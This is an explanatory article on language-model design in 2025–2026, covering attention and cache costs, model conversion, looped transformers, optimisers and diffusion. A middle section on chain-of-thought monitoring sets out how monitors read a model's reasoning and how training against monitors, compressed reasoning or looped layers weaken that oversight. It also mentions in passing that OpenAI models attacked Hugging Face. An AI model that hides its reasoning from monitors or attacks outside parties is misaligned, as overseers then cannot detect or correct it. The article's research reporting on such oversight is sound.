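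The table shows how much data several designs store for one conversation of 1,048,576 tokens. At that length, each KiB per token adds up to one GiB. The figures assume two bytes per number and leave out the windows and fixed memories, which don't grow.

| Model | Method | Cache at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B (scaled up) | GQA in every layer | 256 GiB |
| MiniMax M3 | GQA, mostly with sparse selection | 120 GiB |
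| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | MLA with sparse selection | 81 GiB |
| Kimi K3 | KDA and MLA | 27 GiB |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Sliding windows and global GQA | 22.5 GiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba-2 and GQA | 12 GiB |
| DeepSeek V4 | Compressed attention | 9.6 GiB |

### Positions and training texts

A long-context model needs attention that takes little compute, but it must also handle distances between tokens that were rare or absent in training. Attention by itself does not account for the positions of earlier tokens. Most models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by θ per token, the comparison between the tokens at positions m and n depends on the distance between them, through the angle (m − n)θ.

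Some pairs turn so slowly that a text longer than any in training produces angles that never occurred in training. A method called YaRN rescales the rotations to bring the angles back into the trained range. Qwen3.5 handles 262,144 tokens natively and about a million with YaRN. K3, the Nemotron 3 models and Meta's 816-billion-parameter model instead leave position encoding out of their global layers. The windowed or fixed-memory layers in between still supply information about order.

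Developers usually extend the context late in training, so that fewer tokens have to be processed at the longer lengths, which take more compute per token. Moonshot AI trained K3 in four stages, lengthening the context from 8,000 tokens to a million. Suitable texts are hard to find because long documents become scarcer as the target length increases, as Wang and colleagues note.

### MiniMax's return to full attention, and what followed

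MiniMax built one of the first large hybrids. Its Text-01 model, released in January 2025, and its reasoning model M1, released in June 2025, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M1 accepted a million tokens. In October 2025 the company released M2, which uses full attention in every layer. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives M2's context as 196,608 tokens, less than a fifth of M1's.

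MiniMax (2025) published an explanation on 30 October, after many people asked why it had returned to full attention. The fullest account, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, is by Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training. According to Sun, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including in small-scale experiments. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts. MiniMax designed measurements for this weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. But it could not tell whether the measurements would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

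Sun's other main reason was the software. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but many versions left much of a GPU's computing power idle while it waited for data from memory. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding, which had caused serious problems in M1's reinforcement learning. And it was unclear how to reuse stored computations across requests that begin with the same text, which companies rely on to serve conversations cheaply.

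MiniMax had also tried to convert a partly trained model to a hybrid with sliding windows, but performance fell noticeably as the context grew. Sun attributes this to certain attention heads that learn early in pre-training to retrieve distant text and that later training can hardly change. Engineers could leave those heads alone, but identifying all of them was nearly impossible.

Other developers took this seriously. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025), whose team was betting on hybrids, worried that it might waste a lot of computation on a dead end. *Kimi Linear*, published the same week, reached the opposite conclusion, and Scholak added it to the article a day later. The two results are compatible because Moonshot used a more capable fixed-memory layer and kept a larger share of attention layers. Moonshot also ran its comparison at the modest scale where, by Sun's account, weaknesses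 are easy to miss. K3 has since shown that a hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion parameters, though nobody has trained a full-attention K3 to compare it with.

MiniMax changed its design again in June 2026 with M3, which uses sparse selection in 57 of its 60 layers and accepts a million tokens. Sun co-wrote the paper that describes the method. The method avoids the software problem because Lai and colleagues chose a form of ordinary attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. In October, M3's successor extended sparse selection to all 60 layers.

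In 17 months, MiniMax went from a linear hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention. These reversals are good evidence that the choice of attention method isn't locked in. They also show that a company can be free to change methods without knowing which change will work. The weakness in MiniMax's hybrid appeared only after the company had paid to train a large model.

### Converting finished models and combining parts

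At first, changing the attention design meant training a new model. Lai and colleagues tested whether they could change an existing model instead. They took a model trained with full attention on 2.6 trillion tokens, replaced the attention with sparse selection, and trained it on another 400 billion tokens. The first 40 billion of these were used to warm up the indexer. They compared the result with a model trained on the same total of 3 trillion tokens with full attention throughout.

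After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. On HELMET, a set of more realistic long-text tasks, they scored 45.9 and 46.5. The converted model was worse at finding and ranking relevant passages, a gap that Lai and colleagues list as unfinished work. Before the long-text training, a third model that had used sparse selection from the start did better than both on many of the tests. Conversion is a good way to reuse an existing model, but the result may be slightly worse than a model trained with sparse selection from the start.

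A likely reason this conversion worked when MiniMax's sliding windows had failed is that sparse selection can still select any earlier token. A head that learned to retrieve distant text can keep doing so if the indexer finds the right block, whereas a sliding window removes that text from the layer entirely.

Moonshot has made the same kind of change in a much larger released model. K3, launched in July 2026, used full attention in its 24 MLA layers. K3.1 Pro, announced in October, uses DSA in all 24 and still uses KDA in the other 69 layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the conversion came after pre-training. The cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token because the indexer stores its own keys, which take up 6 KiB (24 layers × 128 numbers × 2 bytes), but each converted layer now reads at most 2,048 tokens in full instead of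 up to a million.

Companies also reuse parts of each other's designs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 34 layers that use Moonshot's KDA and 11 that combine DeepSeek's MLA and DSA. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls the model a "super hybrid" because neither kind of layer uses full attention. The model also uses a scheme from DeepSeek V4 that passes information between blocks in four parallel streams.

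The next table gives the publication of each design and an early adoption by another developer.

| Design | Published | Adopted elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Google, May 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months |
| Sliding window in an open model | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Google's Gemma 2, June 2024 | 9 months |
| MLA | DeepSeek V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
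| Mamba-2 | Tri Dao and Albert Gu, May 2024 | Mistral's Codestral Mamba, July 2024 | 2 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | Nvidia and MIT researchers, December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 months |
| DSA | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
| KDA | Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Upstage's 250-billion-parameter Solar model, July 2026 | 9 months |
| Heavily compressed attention | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, November 2026 | 7 months |

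Most of these gaps are under a year, even though a new attention design usually requires a new pre-training run and new software. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains, for example, that software for running K3 has to manage two kinds of memory. An ordinary cache keeps a separate entry for each token, so the program can reuse the entries from before the point where two conversations diverge. A KDA layer overwrites its memory as it reads, so earlier states are lost unless the program has saved copies. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have this support ready on the day Moonshot released the weights, nine months after Sun listed reusing stored work as an unsolved problem for linear attention.

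### From Gemini 1.5 to an ordinary feature

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context of a million tokens, in February 2024, and reported near-perfect results when the model had to find a single fact hidden in the text. OpenAI matched that length with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic did so with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that August. These models showed that long contexts were feasible and useful, but none of the three companies published how its attention works. Outsiders can't tell whether the models use sparse selection, fixed memories or ordinary attention spread over many chips.

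Open-weight models mostly moved to million-token contexts in 2026. Of the gallery's 11 models from January to March with over 100 billion parameters, only Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has a native context of a million tokens. Of the 13 such models from October and November, 11 are listed with a million-token context.

These 11 have not settled on one design, whereas developers have generally moved to MoE. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab use sliding windows with some global layers. Tencent, Mistral and Z.ai use forms of DSA, while Nvidia relies mainly on Mamba-2. The latest models increasingly combine methods, but developers still disagree about which ones.

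### How much of a million tokens can a model use?

The advertised length is the amount of text that a model accepts. It may use the text much less well than that figure suggests, and how well depends heavily on the task. Lai and colleagues' full-attention model makes this clear. On RULER at 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Following a chain of variable assignments | 97.8 |
| Finding several planted facts | 96.6 |
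| Answering questions from the text | 47.8 |
| Identifying the most common words | 46.4 |

The model found planted facts almost every time, but often failed when it had to count across the whole text. These scores are from the version with full attention, so the failures weren't caused by reducing the computation used for attention. The sparse version's scores followed nearly the same pattern. The model is far weaker than the leading ones, but its results show why a perfect score for finding one hidden fact is weak evidence of how well a model can use a long report or a large program.

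K3 does better on harder questions. Nvidia lists K3's score as 74.7 percent on AA-LCR, an Artificial Analysis test that requires reasoning over sets of documents, though the figure comes from Nvidia's partner rather than an independent test. Each question's documents total about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the length K3 accepts.

Accuracy at a million tokens is harder to establish. Lai and colleagues measured speed at that length, but their accuracy results stop at 128,000 tokens. *Kimi Linear* also reports its RULER comparison at 128,000. Wang and colleagues object that the published accuracy results for earlier tree-based methods cover only lengths used in training.

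Training length is no better guide, because it varies among models with the same advertised context. Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and extended its context to a million during fine-tuning. Aleph Alpha lists its German-English model's native context as 262,144 tokens and a million as extrapolated. Domyn trained its small Edge model on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens but recommends giving it no more than 262,144.

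## What happened when a design change touched readable reasoning?

Redesigns of a network's experts or its attention change what a model costs to run and how much text it can take in, and they caused little argument outside the field. But on 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Safety researchers were alarmed, because reading what a model writes while it works is one of the few ways to find out what it is trying to do.

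### Why overseers read the chain of thought

In a transformer, the information about each token moves up through the layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a model therefore has to put any long enough sequence of reasoning into its chain of thought, which it uses as working memory. Models learn language from human writing, so people can usually read this reasoning. A second AI system, called a monitor, can also read it and look for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and answers.

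Models also write out reasoning they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues trust this tendency less, since training could remove it. The text is an incomplete record, because a model can do part of its reasoning inside the network, and the part it writes may look harmless.

The paper's roughly forty authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, warned that developers could lose this access in several ways. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results does little to keep a model's reasoning legible. Rewarding the reasoning itself may train the model to write whatever the grader scores highly. Rewarding the final answer can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A new architecture might also let a model reason at length without writing anything. The authors asked developers to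 measure monitorability (how well overseers can detect what a model is doing), publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model.

### Running the same layers twice

The technique in The Information's report is recurrent depth, and engineers call a network that uses it a looped transformer. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. A simple recent example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026. A token passes through all 22 of its layers, and the result passes through the same 22 again before the model produces any output. Raschka counts 44 layer applications with the weights of 22 layers.

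The second pass adds no weights, but it nearly doubles the computation. The stack has about 3 billion weights, and the matrix that turns its output into next-token probabilities has roughly half a billion more. At two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight, one pass would take about 7 billion FLOPs per token. Two passes take about 13 billion, because only the stack runs twice.

The KV cache doubles too, since each layer produces different keys and values on the second pass. Boss Zhipin's researchers tried sharing one cache between the passes, but *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that this consistently reduced the gain from looping. The extra memory matters most on small machines. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026), Halloran fixed five bugs that stopped the model from running on Apple computers, but found that it still needed too much memory for agent tasks until the software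 processed long prompts in pieces.

A third pass added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Training a looped model from the start also worked much better than converting a finished one. This makes looping a more expensive change than sparse attention, which Moonshot added to K3 after pre-training. A developer who later wanted to remove the loop without losing performance would probably need another pre-training run.

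Nanbeige4.2's base model scored 63.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while its predecessor of the same size scored 47.6. But the newer model was also trained on more and better data, so we can't tell from these scores how much the loop contributed.

### How much computation does looping save?

A fair test has to separate the benefit of looping from the benefit of simply computing more. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, compares looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with nearly the same computation per token, total weights and KV cache. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, each 1,280 numbers wide. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, making 18 layer applications. The work in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the researchers narrowed the layers to 1,056:

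12 × 1,280² ≈ 19.7 million, and 18 × 1,056² ≈ 20.1 million.

Narrower layers hold fewer weights, so the looped model got 288 experts per layer instead of 192 to make up the difference.

The looped models did better at every size, up to 54 billion weights outside the embeddings. The researchers estimate from curves fitted to these runs that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 6.8 to 18.0 percent. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the reduction was 14.7 percent for the sparsest models. The advantage grew with computation over the range they studied, but it may not keep growing up to the frontier. The Korean model A.X K1, for example, was trained with about 2,500 times 10²¹ FLOPs.

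Using a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model seems to matter for this result. An earlier study of dense models, which *SMELT* cites, found that running a block r times was equivalent to having only about r^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes therefore used as much computation as two blocks but were equivalent to only about 1.4, and the looped models did worse than models without looping. An MoE model can make up for the missing weights by adding experts, which takes almost no extra computation.

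Press reports gave a much larger figure. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, wrote that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Kahn does not name the studies, but savings of that size are typical of weights, not computation. For example, one model in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) stores 44 percent fewer transformer weights than an ordinary 32-layer model because it has only 18 distinct layers, but it reuses layers, so each token still goes through 32.

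### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online overview written the next day, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to that of Huginn, a research model from 2025. Huginn has eight distinct layers. The middle four can repeat, so with r passes a token goes through 4 + 4r layers, counting repeats, or 260 layers at 64 passes. The researchers varied r at random during training, with an average of 32, so that whoever runs the model can choose how much computation it does before each token. Results on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight passes, but results in mathematics and programming improved with more.

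Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He told Kahn that investigators had depended on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, was more concerned about the precedent, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

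Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that must happen one after another before the model produces a token. Pachocki agreed that monitoring was becoming less reliable, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides had signed the 2025 warning. Pachocki and Kokotajlo were both among its authors.

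The reply is reassuring about how deep Astra's computation was at the time. If Astra does loop, it makes far fewer passes than Huginn's 64, and a network of 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than one of 64 layers run once. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, pointed out that the number of passes might be a setting that OpenAI had kept low and could easily raise. An ordinary network has no such setting, because its depth is fixed before training. Whether Astra has one depends on how OpenAI trained it. Huginn worked with more passes than it usually had in training, but other researchers found that looped models became unpredictable when run for more passes than they had been trained with.

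People also disagree about how much computation a model can safely do in sequence without writing it out. The Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger once proposed counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if it never takes more than 100,000 sequential operations without passing information through words. GPT-3 takes about 400 per token, so it could loop 250 times and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute considers this sort of limit nearly worthless. Specialists in circuit complexity had told him that limiting the number of sequential steps restricts what a computation can do only if the limit is very low.

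Tests of models without written reasoning suggest that Irving may be right. The overview's author worked on experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without writing anything. At that rate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long (2 raised to the power ln 2/ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6). The author is not very confident in the 1.3 figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones, but a factor of two could still matter more than it sounds.

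### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed the limit on depth but has not confirmed that Astra uses looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of it, but notes that an ordinary network with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement. OpenAI came closest to confirming it in Kahn's article, where Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers are reported as saying that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The overview attributes that detail to The Information instead.

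Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, discussed the decline in monitorability without mentioning looping. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought, a claim that is not specific to Astra. On 5 December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still called Astra only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

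### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. The gap mostly narrowed when the two models wrote equally long reasoning, though it remained in some tests. Astra could also do far more without any written reasoning, and was much better at following instructions about how to write it. In March, OpenAI had found that the models of the time struggled to follow such instructions. Although Astra was harder to monitor, it behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

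We would expect shorter reasoning from a looped model, which does more work before each token, but also from any more capable model. Raschka compares two ordinary models from the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger Sol. Luna needs 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody took this as a sign that Sol was hiding its reasoning. A loop therefore isn't necessary to explain shorter reasoning. Shorter reasoning could still be harmful, because it gives a monitor less to read, whatever made the model more capable.

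The timing of the changes also counts against looping as the main cause. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased especially during reinforcement learning. The network's design doesn't change during that stage, so the design alone can't explain the increase. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the change in control, but outsiders can't check that judgement, and it doesn't cover the shorter reasoning.

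Pachocki's essay gives three other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pre-training has also made them more capable without written reasoning. The November study supports this third cause. It measures pre-training by perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss, and finds that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. But the study also lists architecture as a factor, so it does not rule out looping as a cause.

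A clear answer would require two models with the same data, training and computation, only one of them looped. *SMELT* trained such pairs but measured prediction loss and test scores, not monitorability. Until someone publishes that comparison for a model like Astra, we can say only that looping may have added to a decline that other causes were enough to produce.

Training can also make reasoning less informative, even when the architecture stays the same. Korbak and colleagues had warned that shaping the chain of thought directly, for example by rewarding shorter chains, might do this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The cause was training that compressed the reasoning in the first model, training against a monitor in the second, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents in the third.

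More training may repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar added a post-training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer, which improved monitorability in all three models. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a model as capable as Astra. UK AISI's latest assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

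### Looped models before and after Astra

| Model or study | Date | Largest size (weights) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training |
| Ouro (ByteDance) | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie | July 2026 | 20 billion | 2 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 4 billion | 2 |
| *SMELT* | August 2026 | 54 billion, without embeddings | 2 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | November 2026 | 0.8 billion | 2 |

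Interest in looping was growing before Astra's design became public. *SMELT* is dated three weeks before The Information's report. Research published in November may also have begun before the report, so its date is weak evidence that Astra prompted it.

The number of passes has fallen since Huginn, and the larger models use two. A race towards hundreds of passes therefore looks less likely, at least while two remains the most efficient choice. But the published models are far smaller than Astra, and the best number for frontier models could be different.

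### Proposals for tracking the effect of architecture

OpenAI published its monitorability results for Astra, as the 2025 paper had asked. But outsiders did not know Astra's design, so they could not tell whether it had contributed to the results. A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a way for companies to share the relevant facts without revealing the whole architecture.

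The main measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computing steps that a model can take without passing information through readable text. Companies would report it as a multiple of the depth of an open-weight model. An outside evaluator could verify the figure without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The reports would cover internal models as well as released ones, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. If the reports covered only released models, a company could spend months developing an opaque design before anyone outside could object.

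Redwood Research also wants companies to let independent experts test monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to publish a policy on architectures that could hide more reasoning. The policy would explain what evidence the company needs before using such a design and how it weighs monitorability against performance. It would also help to know whether a new method improves what a model can do without written reasoning by more than is usual for the same gain in overall ability. draganover asks all the leading laboratories to publish how performance without written reasoning varies with the perplexity of their base models, as OpenAI has done.

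Redwood Research notes that a company can calculate a depth figure before training begins, from the planned architecture, training recipe and settings for use. This is a big advantage over these tests because, in Collingridge's terms, the company would be warned while the design was still easy to change. But the figure ignores some post-training choices that affect monitorability, so it can't replace the tests.

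## Which parts of the method have not changed?

Looping changes the order in which a network's layers run, but not what the layers learn from or how they learn. In those two respects, leading models still resemble GPT-2, from 2019.

### GPT-2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, part by part

The table compares the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose 2.8 trillion weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026.

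| Part | GPT-2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training task | Predict the next token | Predict the next token | Identical |
| Learning rule | Backpropagation | Backpropagation | Identical |
| Overall shape | 48 similar blocks in a row | 93 similar blocks in a row | Identical except for size |
| Residual path | Each step adds its result to a running total | Layers also weight and combine earlier results | Modified |
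| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Modified |
| Feed-forward step | One network with two matrices | 16 of 896 experts and two shared ones, with three matrices each | Modified |
| Token mixing | Full attention in every layer | Fixed memory in 69 layers, sparse attention in 24 | Mostly replaced |
| Position | A learned vector for each position | None | Removed |

Models still use the residual path because gradient training depends on it. In GPT-2, each step computes an update f(x) and adds it to the input: x ← x + f(x). During training, the addition lets the error signal bypass each layer on its way back. Without it, the signal would have to pass through every layer. If each of 93 layers passed on nine-tenths of the signal, the lowest would receive 0.9⁹³, or about 0.006 percent.

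K3 keeps this path but lets layers weight earlier results by an attention score instead of simply summing them. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes this as the only changed component that isn't meant to save computation. The change improves the model slightly but consistently, and adds about 4 percent overhead to training and 2 percent to inference.

Normalisation became simpler. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, so (1, 3) becomes about (0.45, 1.34), and it needs less communication within the chip.

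The feed-forward step now includes an extra multiplication. GPT-2 computes W₂ f(W₁x), while newer models compute W₃[f(W₁x) × W₂x], multiplying the two results in brackets number by number. Raschka says in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that this makes the network more expressive. The function f also changed from GELU to Swish, probably just because Swish takes slightly less computation, and Google's Gemma models still use GELU. Developers have mostly stopped using dropout, which sets random values to zero during training to prevent memorisation, because a model now usually sees each text only once.

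Other models differ from GPT-2 in other parts of their design. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Meituan that stores about 135 billion of its weights in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from late November, has about 750 billion weights and runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so a very large model with a public design now uses looping.

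### Why gradients are hard to replace

For a layer that computes z = Wx, backpropagation needs two results:

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) xᵀ, and ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ (∂L/∂z).

The equation on the left gives the direction for the layer's own weights, and the one on the right passes the error to the layer below. Each takes about as much computation as the layer's forward step, so the forward and backward passes together take about as much as three forward passes. Together they give a direction for every weight in use, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Measuring the same directions by nudging one weight at a time would take an extra forward pass for each weight.

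Evolution strategies do without the backward pass. One round works like this:

1. The software makes n copies of the model and adds a small random change εᵢ to the weights of each.
2. It runs every copy and scores the results.
3. It rescales the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. It moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well: w ← w + η · (1/n) Σ scoreᵢ · εᵢ.

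The rescaled scores serve the same purpose as the advantages in GRPO, but GRPO compares texts written with the same weights, while an evolution strategy compares sets of weights. The score can measure anything, including behaviour that has no derivative.

However, a large network has too many directions to try. If the number of copies n is much smaller than the number of weights N, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true gradient is only about √(n/N). With 10,000 copies of a model with a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.003, so the step is almost at right angles to the true gradient.

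*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) pre-trained a small language model without gradients. The model has six layers of width 256, so it probably has a few million weights, and it predicts text one character at a time. It uses only 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity comes from cutting off values that don't fit in eight bits. Ordinary gradient methods work poorly on such a network because its output changes in jumps. Training needed large populations, and a population of two did much worse on the same data.

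Evolutionary methods have made the most progress after pre-training. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used them instead of reinforcement learning to fine-tune models with billions of weights. Gradients probably have less of an advantage at this stage, because reinforcement learning often provides only one score for a whole answer, while pre-training provides the correct token at every position. Fine-tuning may also need to change the weights in relatively few directions.

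*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution to make a model's answers consistent with what it reports about its own knowledge. The paper argues that standard backpropagation can't optimise the two together because the model processes them as separate inputs. But reinforcement learning can also give a single reward for a pair of answers, so evolution doesn't have a decisive advantage here. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution also lose earlier abilities.

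Local learning rules change each connection using only signals available near it, as brains are thought to do. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically motivated rules on image recognition. The rules worked well on handwritten digits but did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Julien Launay and colleagues later trained small transformers by sending the output error to each layer through fixed random matrices, but these models also performed worse than ones trained with backpropagation. No local rule is known to have trained a model close to the size of a leading language model.

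As codepointer explains, backpropagation trains every expert in K3 and the matrices that produce the keys and values for the fixed-size memory in its Kimi Delta Attention layers. K3 updates the memory itself with a local rule as it processes text.

### New optimisers and smaller numbers

The learning rule has stayed the same, but developers have changed how they use the gradient. For years the standard optimiser was AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradient, and v, of the gradient's square. Its update is

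w ← w − η · (m/√v + λw),

where λ slowly shrinks the weights. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024, evens out the size of the update across directions in a weight matrix instead of across single weights. The matrix of averaged gradients can be written as a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces every strength with 1 and changes the weights by −η · UVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in that direction, while Muon moves equally far in both. Muon needs one running average instead of two and approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

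By July 2025 Moonshot had trained a trillion-parameter model with a version of Muon. *Kimi K2* calls this version MuonClip, because it adds a technique called QK-clip to control instability in attention's queries and keys. K3 uses Per-Head Muon, which treats each attention head separately. Moonshot estimates that K3's new architecture, training and data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into performance, but gives no separate figure for the optimiser. Others still build on Adam. A research model from November 2026 uses AdamH, a version of Adam that also limits the size of the weights.

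Developers have also reduced the precision of the numbers in their models. K3 uses 4 bits for each weight and 8 bits for each value that passes through the network. Four bits allow at most 16 different values, so each group of weights shares a scale factor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses the same 4-bit format to fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Moonshot trained K3 with this rounding from supervised fine-tuning onwards so that the model could adapt to it. Rounding makes gradients hard to use because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero. The usual solution is to run the forward pass with rounded weights, compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, and use it to update a more precise copy of the weights.

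### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models are still trained with backpropagation, but they don't write strictly from left to right. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens and the network predicts them from the rest. To write, the network starts with hidden tokens and fills in several at a time, usually beginning with its most confident predictions. Open-weight diffusion models reportedly write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models with similar accuracy, and commercial systems reportedly write up to ten times as fast.

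A widely cited study from 2025 found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training computation as an ordinary model to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested that figure by training about 1,700 models of various sizes, up to 2.1 billion weights. The table gives the results at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

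| Diffusion model | Training computation relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older measure | 17.8 times |
| Whole text at once, exact measure | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The older measure gives only an upper limit on the model's prediction loss, averaged over random token orders that the model never uses when writing. The exact measure scores the tokens in the order the model would fill them in, and this change alone lowers the measured loss by over a quarter.

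Most of the remaining improvement comes from working in blocks. The model writes the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. The figures for blocks also reflect a design that processes finished and hidden text in separate parts of the network. Smaller blocks take less compute to train, but they also make the model more like an ordinary one, and with blocks of one token it would write strictly from left to right.

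The gap doesn't seem to close with scale. It persisted when Wang and colleagues tripled the computation, and the loss curves fell at nearly the same rate. But even then, they used about 1/8,500 of the computation used for A.X K1.

Faster text generation can still make up for more expensive training if a model has enough users. Suppose a developer uses blocks of 16, which multiply the training cost by 6.3 and let each chip generate 2.5 times as much text. The developer spends an extra 5.3 times the ordinary training bill and saves 60 percent of the ordinary serving bill. This saves money overall only if serving an ordinary model would have cost more than about nine times as much as training it (5.3/0.6 ≈ 8.8).

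Converting an ordinary model avoids much of this cost. Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, from 2025, reached 100 billion weights this way. Ordinary models have also become faster, often by using a small extra network that drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once.

### Other alternatives

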